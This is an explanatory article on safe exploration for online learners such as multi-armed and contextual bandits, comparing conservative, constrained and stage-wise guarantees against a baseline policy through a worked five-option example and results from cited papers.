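# Safe exploration guarantees for online learners acting on real users

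## What does a safety guarantee for a system that learns from its users promise?

Safe exploration is the area of machine learning that studies systems that learn by trial and error where errors can do harm. Many of these systems learn from the people they serve. A news site tries out headlines on its readers, a shop tries out prices on its customers, and both keep changing what they do based on the responses. Such a system is called an online learner because it learns while in use.

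An online learner observes how a user responds to the option it chose, but not how the same user would have responded to another. So it has to explore, which means choosing an action to learn its effect even though another action currently looks better. Some users therefore get a worse option than they would otherwise have had. This concern is as old as the field, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces to 1933 and the design of "ethical" medical trials, meaning trials that yield useful data while doing patients as little harm as possible.

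Over the past decade researchers have proved a good many theorems that limit this cost. Reading them correctly takes a small amount of vocabulary.

### Bandits, policies and regret

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. There are K options, or arms, and T rounds. In each round, one user arrives, the learner picks an option, and it receives a reward, a number that measures how well the choice went. The reward might be 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, or a measure of health after a treatment. Slivkins lists three assumptions behind the basic version: the learner sees only the chosen option's reward, each option's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and all rewards lie between fixed limits. In effect, each user is a random draw from the same unchanging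 population.

In a contextual bandit, the learner also receives information about the user, such as location or device, before it chooses. An option may be excellent for some users and terrible for others, so the aim is to find a good policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A Markov decision process adds a state that the actions change, as when a hard exercise today alters what a pupil can manage tomorrow. A bandit has "no state whatsoever", according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

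The usual yardstick for a learner is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If M is the true average reward of the best option and μ(t) is the true average reward of the option shown to user t, then

R(T) = M × T − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

The learner has to estimate these averages from data. It uses a confidence bound, a limit computed from the data that the true value stays within with a stated probability. In Slivkins's textbook version, an option tried n times has a true average within √(2 ln T / n) of its observed average, and this holds for all options and all T rounds at once with probability at least 1 − 2/T². The interval narrows as the learner tries the option more often.

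### A service with five options

A hypothetical service has a default option that succeeds for 50% of users and four untested alternatives. The alternatives' true success rates, which nobody knows, are 60%, 40%, 40% and 40%. These numbers come from simulations in *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), a paper that set up much of the theory of learning with a performance floor.

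The naive way to find the good alternative is to split users evenly among the options. With 1,000 users, each of the five options gets 200. The default yields 100 successes, the good alternative 120, and the three poor ones 80 each, for a total of 460. Giving everyone the default would have yielded about 500. Compared with the default, the poor options lose 60 successes across 600 users, and the good one gains 20 across 200.

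The owners gave up 40 successes and learned each option's success rate only roughly. By the bound above, with T = 1,000 and n = 200, each observed rate is accurate to within 26 percentage points, which is too coarse to tell 60% from 40%. An ordinary 95% interval would be much tighter, about 7 points either way. It would separate the good alternative from the poor ones, but the good alternative's interval would still overlap the default's. The bound is wider because it has to hold for every option in every round with near certainty.

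### Why low regret is not safety

A learner with low regret sounds like a safe learner. It need not be one, and the running example shows why.

Successive elimination, an algorithm from Slivkins's book, rotates through the options and drops one as soon as its upper confidence bound falls below another's lower bound. Suppose it runs for 50,000 users and, for simplicity, that the observed rates equal the true ones. It drops the three poor options after about 2,160 trials each. By then it has served some 10,800 users and has about 430 fewer successes than the default would have had. It then alternates between the default and the good alternative, and catches up with the default's total at around user 19,500. By the end it has about 27,800 successes to the default's 25,000, and its regret is under 2,200, compared with 5,000 for the default.

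Regret therefore correctly ranks the learner above the trusted existing option, even though the learner was behind that option for 19,500 users. Regret is measured against the best option, which nobody knows at the start, and it is a single total, so gains for later users can offset losses for earlier users, who are different people. Tighter confidence bounds would make the period of losses much shorter, but the losses would still come before the gains.

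Other algorithms have the same problem. Slivkins calls the exploration phase of an even simpler method, which tries every option equally often and then commits to one, "terrible", yet its average regret per user still shrinks towards zero as T grows. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) calls the large initial regret of most existing algorithms for its setting unsafe and unacceptable in many practical systems. In *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016), Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz proved that under any reasonable strategy, regret at first grows almost in proportion to the number of users, because the learner cannot yet tell the options apart and draws them nearly evenly. The slow logarithmic growth described in textbooks begins only in a final phase, which they think may often be out of reach in applications. Their theorem gives only a minimum length for the first phase, which can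 last longer. The minimum is about seven users for the five options above, and it increases as the options become harder to distinguish.

Regret theorems also mostly concern expected regret, which is an average over many hypothetical runs, whereas a service has only one run. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied algorithms designed to make expected regret grow as slowly as possible. They found that, for most continuous reward distributions, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x. In a run of T steps, the probability of regret proportional to T is therefore roughly 1/T.

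The usual cause is early bad luck with the best option. Suppose the learner always shows the option with the highest upper confidence bound, and the 60% option happens to fail for nearly all of the first users who get it. Its upper bound can then drop below the default's and stay there for a long time. During that time, the learner rarely shows the option, so it gathers little evidence that would correct the mistake. Overrating a poor option, by contrast, corrects itself, because the learner keeps showing it and collecting evidence against it.

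The risk is smaller in the running example because success-or-failure rewards make the tail lighter. Fan and Glynn's formula gives a decay of about 1/x^1.32 here. The risk grows when the two best options are close together or when rewards are continuous. Doubling the exploration thins the tail to a decay of 1/x² or faster, but more users then get inferior options in an ordinary run. Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to much broader classes of rewards in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. They call expected regret a "coarse summary" and point to clinical trials, where one bad run means many patients get the worse treatment.

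### The five parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee has to specify five things: the quantity it protects, the point of comparison, how it adds up losses over time and across people, the probability of failure it allows, and the assumptions it needs. Two theorems can both be called "safe" and differ on all five. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the diversity of such formulations makes it hard to get a systematic view of the field.

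A safety guarantee protects whatever quantity the designers chose to measure. In a medical trial, that may be health. In Slivkins's list of applications, it is clicks for a news page and revenue for an advertising system. Wu and colleagues motivate their theorem with a fictional company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, so the guarantee in their example protects the company. Whether its users benefit depends on how well clicks reflect their interests, which the theorem does not address.

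As the point of comparison, most of this literature takes the baseline policy, the existing and trusted one. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) makes the assumption explicit: there is a production system whose actions one can always execute without risk, and safety means doing at least as well. Wu and colleagues allow some slack, the tolerated loss α. If μ₀ is the baseline's average reward, they require

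μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t for every t up to T.

With α = 0.1 and a default of 50%, the running average must never fall below 45%. The learner can use any surplus above that line, called the exploration budget, for trials. Choosing α is a business decision; the workshop talk *Conservative Exploration in Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* ties it to the risk that the system's manager is willing to take.

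Guarantees that look alike can differ in when they add up the results. The even spread over 1,000 users meets the 10% condition at the end, with 460 successes against the required 450, but whether it meets the condition throughout depends on the order. If the service rotates through the options, the running average stays near 46%. If it tests the three poor options first, it has about 240 successes after 600 users, when the condition requires 270. A guarantee that applies only at the end would allow both schedules, while one that applies to the running total in every round would rule out the second. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies a compromise in which the condition has to hold only at checkpoints, such as every few days. A stage-wise constraint is stricter than any of these because it must hold for each round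 on its own, so good results for earlier users cannot offset a bad option now.

Losses are also summed over people, and a guarantee on the total does not limit how unevenly they fall. Baek (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, examined how the burden of exploration falls on different groups, with warfarin dosing across races and age groups as the test case. Policies with optimal regret divided the burden least fairly, placing exploration on the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible. This unfairness is avoidable, since Baek also constructed policies that divide the burden fairly with a small reduction in total reward.

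The failure probability δ applies to runs of the learner, not to individual users. At δ = 5%, the confidence bounds may be wrong in up to 5% of runs, and the theorem sets no limit on the loss in those runs. An operator with 200 separate learners at δ = 1% should be prepared for two such failures. Some guarantees drop δ and hold only in expectation, which can be much weaker. A learner that matches the default in nine runs out of ten and fails every user in the tenth still earns 90% of the default's reward on average, so it satisfies the condition with α = 0.1.

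The inequality above adds up true success rates, leaving out the luck of individual users. In the evenly rotated trial, the expected total is 460, but the actual count will fall below 450 about one time in four without violating the theorem. An operator watching a dashboard should know this. The convention is sensible because no algorithm can control luck, and the default's results fluctuate just as much.

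The other four parts of the guarantee apply to a real service only if the assumptions hold there. The common assumptions are that reward distributions are stable and that the baseline is actually safe, and each family of methods adds its own.

### Four families of methods

Conservative bandits keep the cumulative reward above a minimum, as in Wu and colleagues' inequality. Constrained bandits apply a limit to each action. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) requires every round's choice to lie in a set of safe actions, and *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) requires the expected reward in every round to meet a threshold set below the expected reward of a known baseline action. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform by reweighting outcomes recorded under another policy. In safe policy improvement, the operator uses such an estimate and releases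 the new policy only if the data show, with high confidence, that it is no worse than the baseline. In the table, a propensity is the old policy's probability of choosing the logged action.

| | Conservative bandits | Constrained bandits | Off-policy evaluation | Safe policy improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During learning | During learning | Before release | Before release |
| Quantity | Total reward so far | Reward or cost of each action | A policy's average reward (an estimate only) | Average reward of the released policy |
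| Comparison point | A share 1 − α of the baseline's reward | A fixed limit | None built in | The baseline policy |
| Adding up | Over all users so far, in every round or at checkpoints | Usually none: each round counts alone | Average over users | Average over users |
| Failure probability | δ for the whole run | δ for the whole run | δ for a bound on the estimate | δ for each release decision |
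| Main assumptions | Stable rewards, a safe baseline | A known safe action, a known form (often linear) for rewards or costs | Known propensities, data on the actions the new policy would take | The same, and future users who resemble past ones |

The two families on the right check a new policy before any user meets it, which seems more cautious, but they depend on data from earlier exploration. If the service in the running example has shown every past user the default, its logs hold no outcomes for the four alternatives, and reweighting the logs cannot supply them. Some users will have to try the 40% options before anyone can know how those options perform.

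## How can a learner explore without falling far below the existing policy?

The owners of the service therefore need a rule for how many such trials they can afford, and when. Conservative bandits supply one through a kind of bookkeeping. The learner keeps track of its exploration budget, the margin by which it meets the constraint set by Wu and colleagues:

Z(t) = μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) − (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

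As before, μ₀ is the default's average reward and α the tolerated loss. The constraint holds as long as Z(t) never drops below zero.

In the running example with α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.45 successes per user. The default averages 0.5, so each time the learner shows it, the budget grows by 0.05 on average. An unknown option might never succeed, so showing it once could use up 0.45 of the budget. The learner must therefore show the default to the first nine users before it can show an alternative to user 10.

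### Saving first, or saving along the way

The obvious strategy, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to save up the whole budget before exploring. The learner shows everyone the default until the budget covers the largest total loss that an ordinary bandit algorithm could plausibly incur, then switches to that algorithm permanently.

The wait can be very long. The usual bound on that loss is on the order of √(KT log(log T / δ)), where K now counts only the alternatives to the default. With four alternatives, 10,000 users and δ = 5%, the bound is about 457 successes if the leading constant is 1. At 0.05 successes per round, the service would show the default to more than 9,100 of its 10,000 users before trying anything else.

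Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose instead, spends the budget as it comes in. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".) It goes through the same steps for every user:

1. It computes a lower and an upper confidence bound for each alternative. The lower bound starts at zero, since average rewards cannot be negative.
2. It takes the option with the highest upper bound as its candidate, just as an ordinary UCB algorithm would.
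3. It works out the smallest budget it could have after showing the candidate. For this it values the candidate, and every alternative it has shown so far, at the current lower bound.
4. If the result is zero or more, it shows the candidate. Otherwise it shows the default.

The safety proof relies on the confidence intervals, which all contain the true values in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the true budget is at least as large as the one calculated in step 3, so an exploratory pull cannot make it negative, and a default round only increases it.

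The algorithm is more cautious over its first few thousand users than the constraint requires. Suppose again that the observed rates equal the true ones, with δ = 5% and the simpler of the paper's two confidence intervals. The lower bound of the 60% option stays at zero for its first 100 or so trials. By then each 40% option has had about 50 trials, which makes 250 exploratory rounds. Each of these required nine default rounds, so 2,500 users have passed. The expected number of successes is 1,245, compared with 1,250 if everyone had received the default and the minimum of 1,125 that the constraint allows. The learner has used only 5 of the 125 successes it was allowed to lose, because it counted every exploratory round as a total failure when on average nearly half succeeded. The paper's tighter interval shortens this phase to about 700 users.

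Exploration then speeds up. Step 3 also applies the current lower bounds to past rounds, so as evidence for an option accumulates, the learner credits that option's earlier trials with more reward. With the simpler interval, the good option's lower bound passes 0.45 after about 2,500 trials, and showing it no longer uses any of the budget.

The algorithm as described requires a known μ₀, which is reasonable for a default that has been in use for years. If μ₀ is unknown, the learner can estimate it as it goes, using whichever end of the default's confidence interval gives the smaller budget. This raises the main constant in the extra regret from the safety constraint from 6 to 7. In both cases, μ₀ has to stay constant, regardless of how the learner's actions affect its users.

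### The price of the constraint

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint at all times, and its regret is at most of the order

√(TKL) + KL / (αμ₀).

L is the logarithmic factor from the confidence intervals, which depends on K and δ and grows very slowly with T. The first term is the regret of an ordinary UCB algorithm. The second is the extra regret from the safety constraint, which is larger when the tolerated loss is small or the default's reward is low, since both make the budget grow slowly.

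In the regret bound for Conservative UCB, the constraint adds a separate term to the regret from learning. This term grows only slowly with T, through L, so the added regret per user shrinks towards zero. In the original analysis of BudgetFirst, the constraint instead multiplies all the regret from learning by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the running example.

Even a one-time addition to regret can be large. The paper also gives a more detailed bound with explicit constants, and for the five options above, most of that bound comes from the constraint. The bound falls below the regret of showing everyone the default only after about 300,000 users with the simpler interval, or about 42,000 with the tighter one. Actual regret should be well below the bound, but for a service with a few thousand users, the theorem guarantees safety without any useful guarantee of improvement.

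In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the extra regret caused by the constraint. Wu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that meets the constraint, there is some set of options on which its expected regret is at least the larger of two quantities, one of order √(KT) and the other of order K/(αμ₀). Conservative UCB matches this lower bound up to the factor L. Their proof uses the constraint only at the final round, so the lower bound still holds when an operator checks only the final total.

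"Worst case" hides a good deal here, because the price ought to depend on how good the default is. If it is nearly optimal, the rounds spent showing it cost almost nothing. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Let Δ₀ be the gap between the best option's average reward and the default's. They prove upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithmic factors, in which the price is of the order

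K × Δ₀ / (αμ₀ × (αμ₀ + Δ₀)).

In the running example, Δ₀ is 0.1 and the extra regret from the safety constraint is about 13 per option, compared with 20 under the older formula. If the best alternative succeeded for only 51% of users, the newer formula would give about 3.

Their argument also strengthens the case for BudgetFirst somewhat. In the original analysis, BudgetFirst saves enough to cover the regret of the entire run. But an ordinary algorithm's total regret grows like √t, while the loss it may incur without drawing on savings grows in proportion to t, so the shortfall peaks early and then shrinks. Saving for the peak is enough, and its size depends on T only through logarithmic factors. With the same rough constants as before, the wait in the running example falls from over 9,100 users to about 2,800, and it barely changes if the service expects a million users. However, this calculation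 requires Δ₀, and an operator who knew how much better the best option was would have less need to explore. For the realistic case where Δ₀ is unknown, Yang and colleagues use lower confidence bounds, much as in Conservative UCB, and obtain the same order of regret.

The running example comes from Wu and colleagues' simulations, which averaged about 4,000 runs for each data point. One set varied α from 0 to 1 with 10,000 users, and the other increased the number of users with α fixed at 0.1. Conservative UCB's regret rose as α shrank, but with α at 0.1 it did nearly as well as ordinary UCB once there were enough users. Having to learn the default's reward made little difference. Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the constraint only at the end, achieved very low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. Checking only the final total therefore leaves much more room to explore early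 in practice, although it does not improve the worst-case bound.

All this assumes that each option has a fixed average reward. Wu and colleagues also treat the adversarial case, in which the default's reward stays fixed but the rewards of the alternatives may follow any sequence, even one designed to hurt the learner. The safety check becomes simpler, because the learner adds up the rewards it has received and assumes that the next exploratory pull will earn nothing. But the extra regret from the safety constraint rises from KL/(αμ₀) to about KL²/(αμ₀)². With αμ₀ = 0.05, the factor 1/(αμ₀) is 20, and its square is 400. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the increase reflects the difficulty of the problem or a weakness of their algorithm or analysis.

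### Personalised options and less caution

Few services choose among five options that are the same for everyone. In linear contextual bandits, d numerical features describe each combination of user and option, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights the learner does not know. Each trial gives the learner information about all options with similar features, so it learns more from each exploratory pull.

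CLUCB, the algorithm from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, applies the budget test to this setting. It keeps a set of weights consistent with the data and finds the option that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then sums the features of all exploratory choices so far, including the new one, and computes their value under the least favourable weights. If the constraint still holds, it shows the option; otherwise it does what the baseline policy would have done for that user. The regret bound is that of the ordinary linear algorithm, roughly d√T, plus a term that does not grow with T, because CLUCB falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times.

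In simulations with 100 options and four features, CLUCB never violated the constraint during the first 1,000 rounds at any value of α, whereas the unconstrained algorithm violated it in a significant share of those rounds. A later variant, *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022), covers learners that know the distribution of users' circumstances but can't observe the circumstances themselves, which adds a second constant term to the regret bound.

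CLUCB is safe, but it is slow for the same reason as Conservative UCB above. Garcelon and colleagues tested this by building an "oracle" version of the non-contextual algorithm that knew its true budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, so the constraint itself added little regret in their simulation, and nearly all of the loss came from pessimistic estimates of the budget.

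They made two changes. The first replaces the separate lower bounds for past choices with the rewards the learner actually received, minus an allowance for luck. Good and bad luck partly cancel out over many rounds, so this allowance grows only with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds. In the running example, the learner has 120 successes in its first 250 exploratory rounds. Under the same noise assumption, the new method credits the learner with about 23 of them, while the old method credits it with none.

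The second change applies when the preferred candidate fails the test. CLUCB then shows the baseline option, from which it learns little. The improved algorithm instead shows the option with the highest upper confidence bound among those that pass, provided that bound exceeds the baseline's reward, so it can keep learning while it rebuilds the budget.

Garcelon and colleagues could prove only better constants, not a better order of regret, but their experiments are more encouraging. They generated 70 random problems with ten options each and reported the one where their method helped least, which still cut regret by more than 51%. On ratings of 40 jokes by about 19,000 people, with α = 0.01, its regret was less than half of CLUCB's.

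They also worked out what an operator gains by checking the constraint only at fixed checkpoints. At each step, the learner calculates whether it could still meet the condition at the next checkpoint by showing the default from now on. It can therefore count future default rounds toward the condition. With a check every 1,000 users in the running example, it could try unknown options on all of the first 100 users and then show the default to the other 900. That is still one user in ten, but the risk comes earlier. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the regret bound no longer includes a term for the constraint. If they can come at any time, the learner must meet the condition at every step and gains nothing.

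A weighted sum often describes people's preferences poorly. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) extended the approach to general reward models, including those for which nobody knows how to compute a useful set of plausible parameters. Their method treats the model as a regression oracle, meaning any prediction method whose total error over time has a known limit. It explores by inverse gap weighting, which gives most of the probability to the option with the highest predicted reward and gives every other option less the further its prediction lags behind. The budget test uses the running total of the predictions, with an allowance for their total error. Deb and colleagues report that their algorithms clearly outperformed the existing baseline in experiments on real-world data and kept the guarantee.

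The constraint here is still relative to a baseline. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) contrasts it with constrained contextual bandits, which use similar oracles but maximise reward while keeping a separate cost within a budget. A learner could stay within that budget and still fall too far below the baseline, or the reverse.

### When actions have lasting effects

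Everything so far relies on the assumption that showing the default always adds αμ₀ to the budget. This may not hold in a Markov decision process, where actions change the state that later users or sessions start from. For example, suppose a tutoring system tries a few unsuitable exercises on a pupil and then returns to the trusted curriculum. The exercises may have discouraged the pupil, so that the curriculum works less well than if the system had followed it from the start. The system then continues to fall behind the baseline even while following it.

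*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gave the first analysis of this case. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error in such processes. Under the paper's constraint, the sequence of policies that the learner actually used must have an expected total reward, from the original starting state, of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. This is a compromise, because the other options have drawbacks. A constraint on the policies' long-run average rewards would allow a policy to do badly for a long time before it reaches its average. No learner can guarantee a constraint on the rewards actually received, because even the optimal policy can have an unlucky run. An average over everything the learner might have done would be ideal, but the learner sees only one history and cannot estimate that average.

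The CUCRL2 algorithm works in episodes and follows one policy throughout each. Because it can't switch policies partway, it has to limit the length of an episode in advance, so no episode may be more than one step longer than the previous one. From the data, it builds a set of plausible models of the environment and selects the policy that looks best under the most favourable model. It then evaluates that policy and all its earlier ones under unfavourable models, with a deduction for the time a policy needs to settle into its long-run behaviour. If the new policy fails this test, the algorithm runs the baseline instead.

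The constraint again holds with high probability, and total regret is still of order √T. But the bound on time spent on the baseline is also of order √T, whereas in bandits it is constant or nearly so. The theorem also assumes ergodicity, meaning that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. This rules out permanent mistakes, which is a strong assumption to make about pupils or patients. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a learner can do without this assumption.

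One experiment tested CUCRL2 on a small inventory problem in which a manager orders stock each month. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step, against an optimum of 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never violated the constraint, while the unconstrained version violated it for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps.

Safe exploration is much easier if the process restarts after a fixed number of steps, for example with a new pupil each time. Each episode then behaves like one round of a bandit, and a conservative learner needs the baseline for a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically. Yang and colleagues showed that the earlier bound for this case overstated the loss due to the safety requirement by a factor of S × H², where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. With ten states and ten steps, that factor is 1,000.

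These methods still need a model of the environment, which limits them to small problems. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't need one. The learner reweights trajectories from earlier policies to estimate how a new policy would do, subtracts a margin for error, and applies the same budget test. The reward lost to the constraint again grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. However, the policies must be similar enough for data from one to be informative about another, so the designers must restrict the set of policies in advance.

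### When users only compare

Users often give no numerical reward. A chatbot may show two answers and ask which is better, and developers use this feedback to fine-tune language models. Researchers call learning from such comparisons a dueling bandit problem. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) showed that a learner using CLUCB's budget test can fail completely to learn in this setting, though it stays safe.

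Deb and colleagues assume that each item has a hidden utility and that the probability of a user preferring x to y depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Adding 10 to every utility therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged. CLUCB's test, however, needs a lower bound on the total utility of what the learner has shown. Even unlimited comparisons can leave the overall level of utility uncertain, so this bound may never improve and the learner may never be allowed to explore. Deb and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example in which regret grows in proportion to T, even though the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly. They attribute the problem to reusing the test unchanged. When the baseline's utilities are known, a test based on differences from the baseline could work.

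Their own solution bases the constraint on an item's score, defined as its probability of beating the best available item. This probability depends only on utility differences. The best item scores exactly ½ because it would tie with itself, so the learner has a fixed reference point without any estimation. At every time, the total score of the better item in each displayed pair must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total score.

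The learner can bound how far a pair of items falls short of the best item. If the pair's average utility gap is at most c, the better item in the pair has a score of at least ½ − c/4. Suppose the baseline's score is 0.4 and α = 0.05, so the learner must average at least 0.38 per round. A pair with c = 0.2 has a guaranteed score of 0.45 and adds 0.07 to the budget. A pair with c = 1 has a guaranteed score of only 0.25 and subtracts 0.13. Showing the baseline adds 0.02, so seven rounds of it would add enough to the budget to show the second pair once.

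The learner must still choose what to display next to the baseline. A literal translation of the older algorithms would show the baseline twice, so the user's choice would be random and the learner would get no information when it most needed it. Any pair that contains the baseline is safe, because only the better item counts. The new algorithm, MaxInP-BC, therefore pairs the baseline with whichever still-promising item makes the comparison most informative. Deb and colleagues prove that this comparison tests at least half as much uncertainty as the rejected pair would have, which is enough for learning to continue.

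The fallback works because of a lenient definition of safety, which counts a user as fully served if they see the baseline answer next to a terrible one. That may be fair for search results, where people can ignore the bad answer, but less so where reading it does harm. The paper mentions as future work a stricter version that requires every displayed pair to meet the standard.

For linear utilities, the constraint holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and regret is of the order

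d√T / κ + Δ d² / (κ² α² s²),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, Δ is the largest utility gap between the best item and the baseline, and s is the baseline's lowest possible score. κ measures how strongly preferences respond to utility differences where they respond least. The second term, the price of safety, does not grow with T. It can be enormous all the same: if utilities may differ by up to 4, κ is about 0.018 and 1/κ² is over 3,000.

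The experiments suggest that the safety constraint adds far less regret. Deb and colleagues ran 50 simulated instances of 10,000 rounds each, with 50 items per round and ten features. About 14% of the items ranked above the baseline. With α = 0.05, the safety ratio, which is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, has to stay at or above 0.95. Without the constraint, the average ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below the limit for roughly the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC kept the average ratio at 0.991 or above, with 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained learner. Always choosing the baseline gave 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC. A second algorithm for general utilities, tested with α = 0.02, kept the ratio at 1.014 or above, with 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart.

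These ratios are averages over the 50 instances, so single runs may have dipped lower. More importantly, the theorem does not cover them, because the experiments used confidence intervals for MaxInP-BC that were a twentieth of the width the proof requires. That factor was chosen on separate runs, and the paper describes the reported safety as empirical. In the oracle experiment on ordinary bandits, the proven intervals were also much wider than the data seemed to need. An operator can narrow the intervals to learn faster, but then has only past runs as evidence that the constraint will hold. Keeping the proven width preserves the guarantee, but any improvement may take a very long time.

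## Can harm be limited in every round, not only in total?

Even a conservative learner that keeps its proven confidence intervals can treat many users in a row very badly. Suppose the service in the running example has shown the default to 10,000 users. With α = 0.1, its exploration budget is now 500. Each failed trial reduces the budget by 0.45, so the learner could give the next 1,111 users nothing and still satisfy Wu and colleagues' condition in every round.

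Under the textbook confidence bound, a learner drops an always-failing option after about 75 users. But if the owners added 14 new options at once and all of them were broken, Conservative UCB would try each one about 75 times. About 1,050 users in a row would get nothing, and every one of those rounds would pass the budget test.

How much a per-round limit matters depends on the service. A reader who sees a dull headline loses little, but a patient who gets a useless drug loses a good deal, even if 10,000 earlier patients got the standard treatment.

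### Budgets that let good rounds pay for bad ones

So far, the reward has also been the measure of harm. Constrained bandits give each action a separate cost. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of an app that sends notifications. The reward is engagement, and the cost is the chance that people tire of the notifications and opt out. The same setup applies to a drug that relieves a symptom but has side effects.

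The loosest way to limit such harm is to cap its total. In "bandits with knapsacks", each action uses up a random amount of some resource, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as it can before the resource runs out. This works well for an advertising budget, since a dollar spent on Monday is worth the same as one spent on Friday, but it works badly for side effects, because capping their total doesn't affect who suffers them.

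Other algorithms aim to keep the average cost per round below a limit b. A common method adds a penalty to each option's predicted loss, equal to its predicted cost times a weight. The learner raises the weight after costs exceed b and lowers it after they fall below b. The theorems for these algorithms bound the sum of deviations from b, in which costs below b offset costs above it.

In such a sum, the deviations can cancel. Suppose b is a 5% complaint rate, and the learner alternates between policies with complaint rates of 7% and 3%. After 10,000 users, the deviations add up to zero. Yet the learner exceeded the limit for 5,000 users, which led to about 100 complaints more than the limit allows for those users. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, from November 2026, therefore counts only the overshoots:

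V(T) = max(0, c(1) − b) + max(0, c(2) − b) + … + max(0, c(T) − b),

where c(t) is the expected cost of the policy in round t. Cancellation distorts regret too. A learner that breaks the limit can earn more than any policy that respects it, and these illicit gains can hide losses in other rounds.

The paper's algorithm chooses the penalty weight afresh for every user:

1. Two prediction models estimate each option's loss and cost.
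2. The learner calculates how it would choose if it ignored cost, using inverse gap weighting as Deb and colleagues do. If the predicted cost of that choice is within b, the weight is zero.
3. Otherwise it searches for the smallest weight that brings the predicted cost down to b. If the cost jumps past b at some weight, it mixes the choices on either side of the jump.
4. The weight has a ceiling of 2/m, where m is a margin by which at least one policy is known to stay below the limit.

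Because the weight depends only on current predictions, the learner can't carry over unused allowance from earlier rounds. With high probability, the total overshoot V(T) is at most of the order √(KTE), where K is the number of options and E is roughly the total squared error of the predictions. Regret is at most of the order √(KTE)/m.

This still isn't a guarantee for each user. With five options, 10,000 users and E = 5, √(KTE) is 500. Even with a leading constant of 1, the theorem would allow an average overshoot of 5 percentage points per user, as large as the complaint limit. The average shrinks as T grows, but early users will probably experience more of the overshoot than later ones.

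The basic version also lets the learner exceed b for one group if it stays below b for others, because c(t) is an average over everyone who might arrive. A second version applies the limit to each user's circumstances. Its guarantees have the same rates and hold even if an adversary chooses the order in which users arrive, but it requires a choice with margin m for every kind of user.

The simulations used machines rather than people. In one, the learner chose among six controllers for a drone, with a limit on how far the drone went past its target height. In the other, it chose among eight thermostat schedules for a building, with a limit on discomfort. Over ten runs of each, the new algorithm's total overshoot was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two older methods, which adjust the weight from past deviations. Its regret on the drone was 57, against 94 and 88 for the older methods. Those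 methods start with a weight of zero and react only after breaking the limit. On the drone, they took about 10,000 episodes to settle, while the new algorithm took under 1,000.

In a further test, the experimenters set the ceiling in step 4 too low for the building, and discomfort stayed at almost three times the limit for the whole run. An operator who overestimates the margin m could also set the ceiling too low.

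### Keeping every action within the limit

A stage-wise constraint applies to each round separately, not to an average over time. In the version that Pacchiano and colleagues study, the chosen action's expected cost must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be at most τ in every round of the run. Their algorithm is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. In each round, it computes the highest expected cost each action could have, given the data, and discards every action for which this exceeds τ. It then picks the remaining action with the highest possible reward.

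The set of permitted actions is small at first and grows with the data. Suppose a clinic can blend a new treatment with an existing one, and the rate of side effects changes linearly with the new treatment's share of the blend. The existing treatment causes side effects in 10% of patients, the limit is 20%, and nobody knows the rate for the new treatment. In the worst case it is 100%, so the learner may use at most 11% of the new treatment. Once the data show that the rate is at most 40%, the learner may use up to a third. If the true rate is 25%, the learner can approach but not exceed two thirds.

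The first steps are slow because cautious blends give little information about the new treatment. In an 11% blend, the new treatment has about a ninth of its full effect. If the random variation between patients stays the same, the learner needs about 81 times as many patients to estimate the full effect as precisely as it would by giving the new treatment alone.

The theorems reflect this difficulty. Let r₀ and c₀ be the reward and cost of the known safe action, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let d be the number of features that describe an action. Regret is at most of the order

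(1 + (1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)) × d√T,

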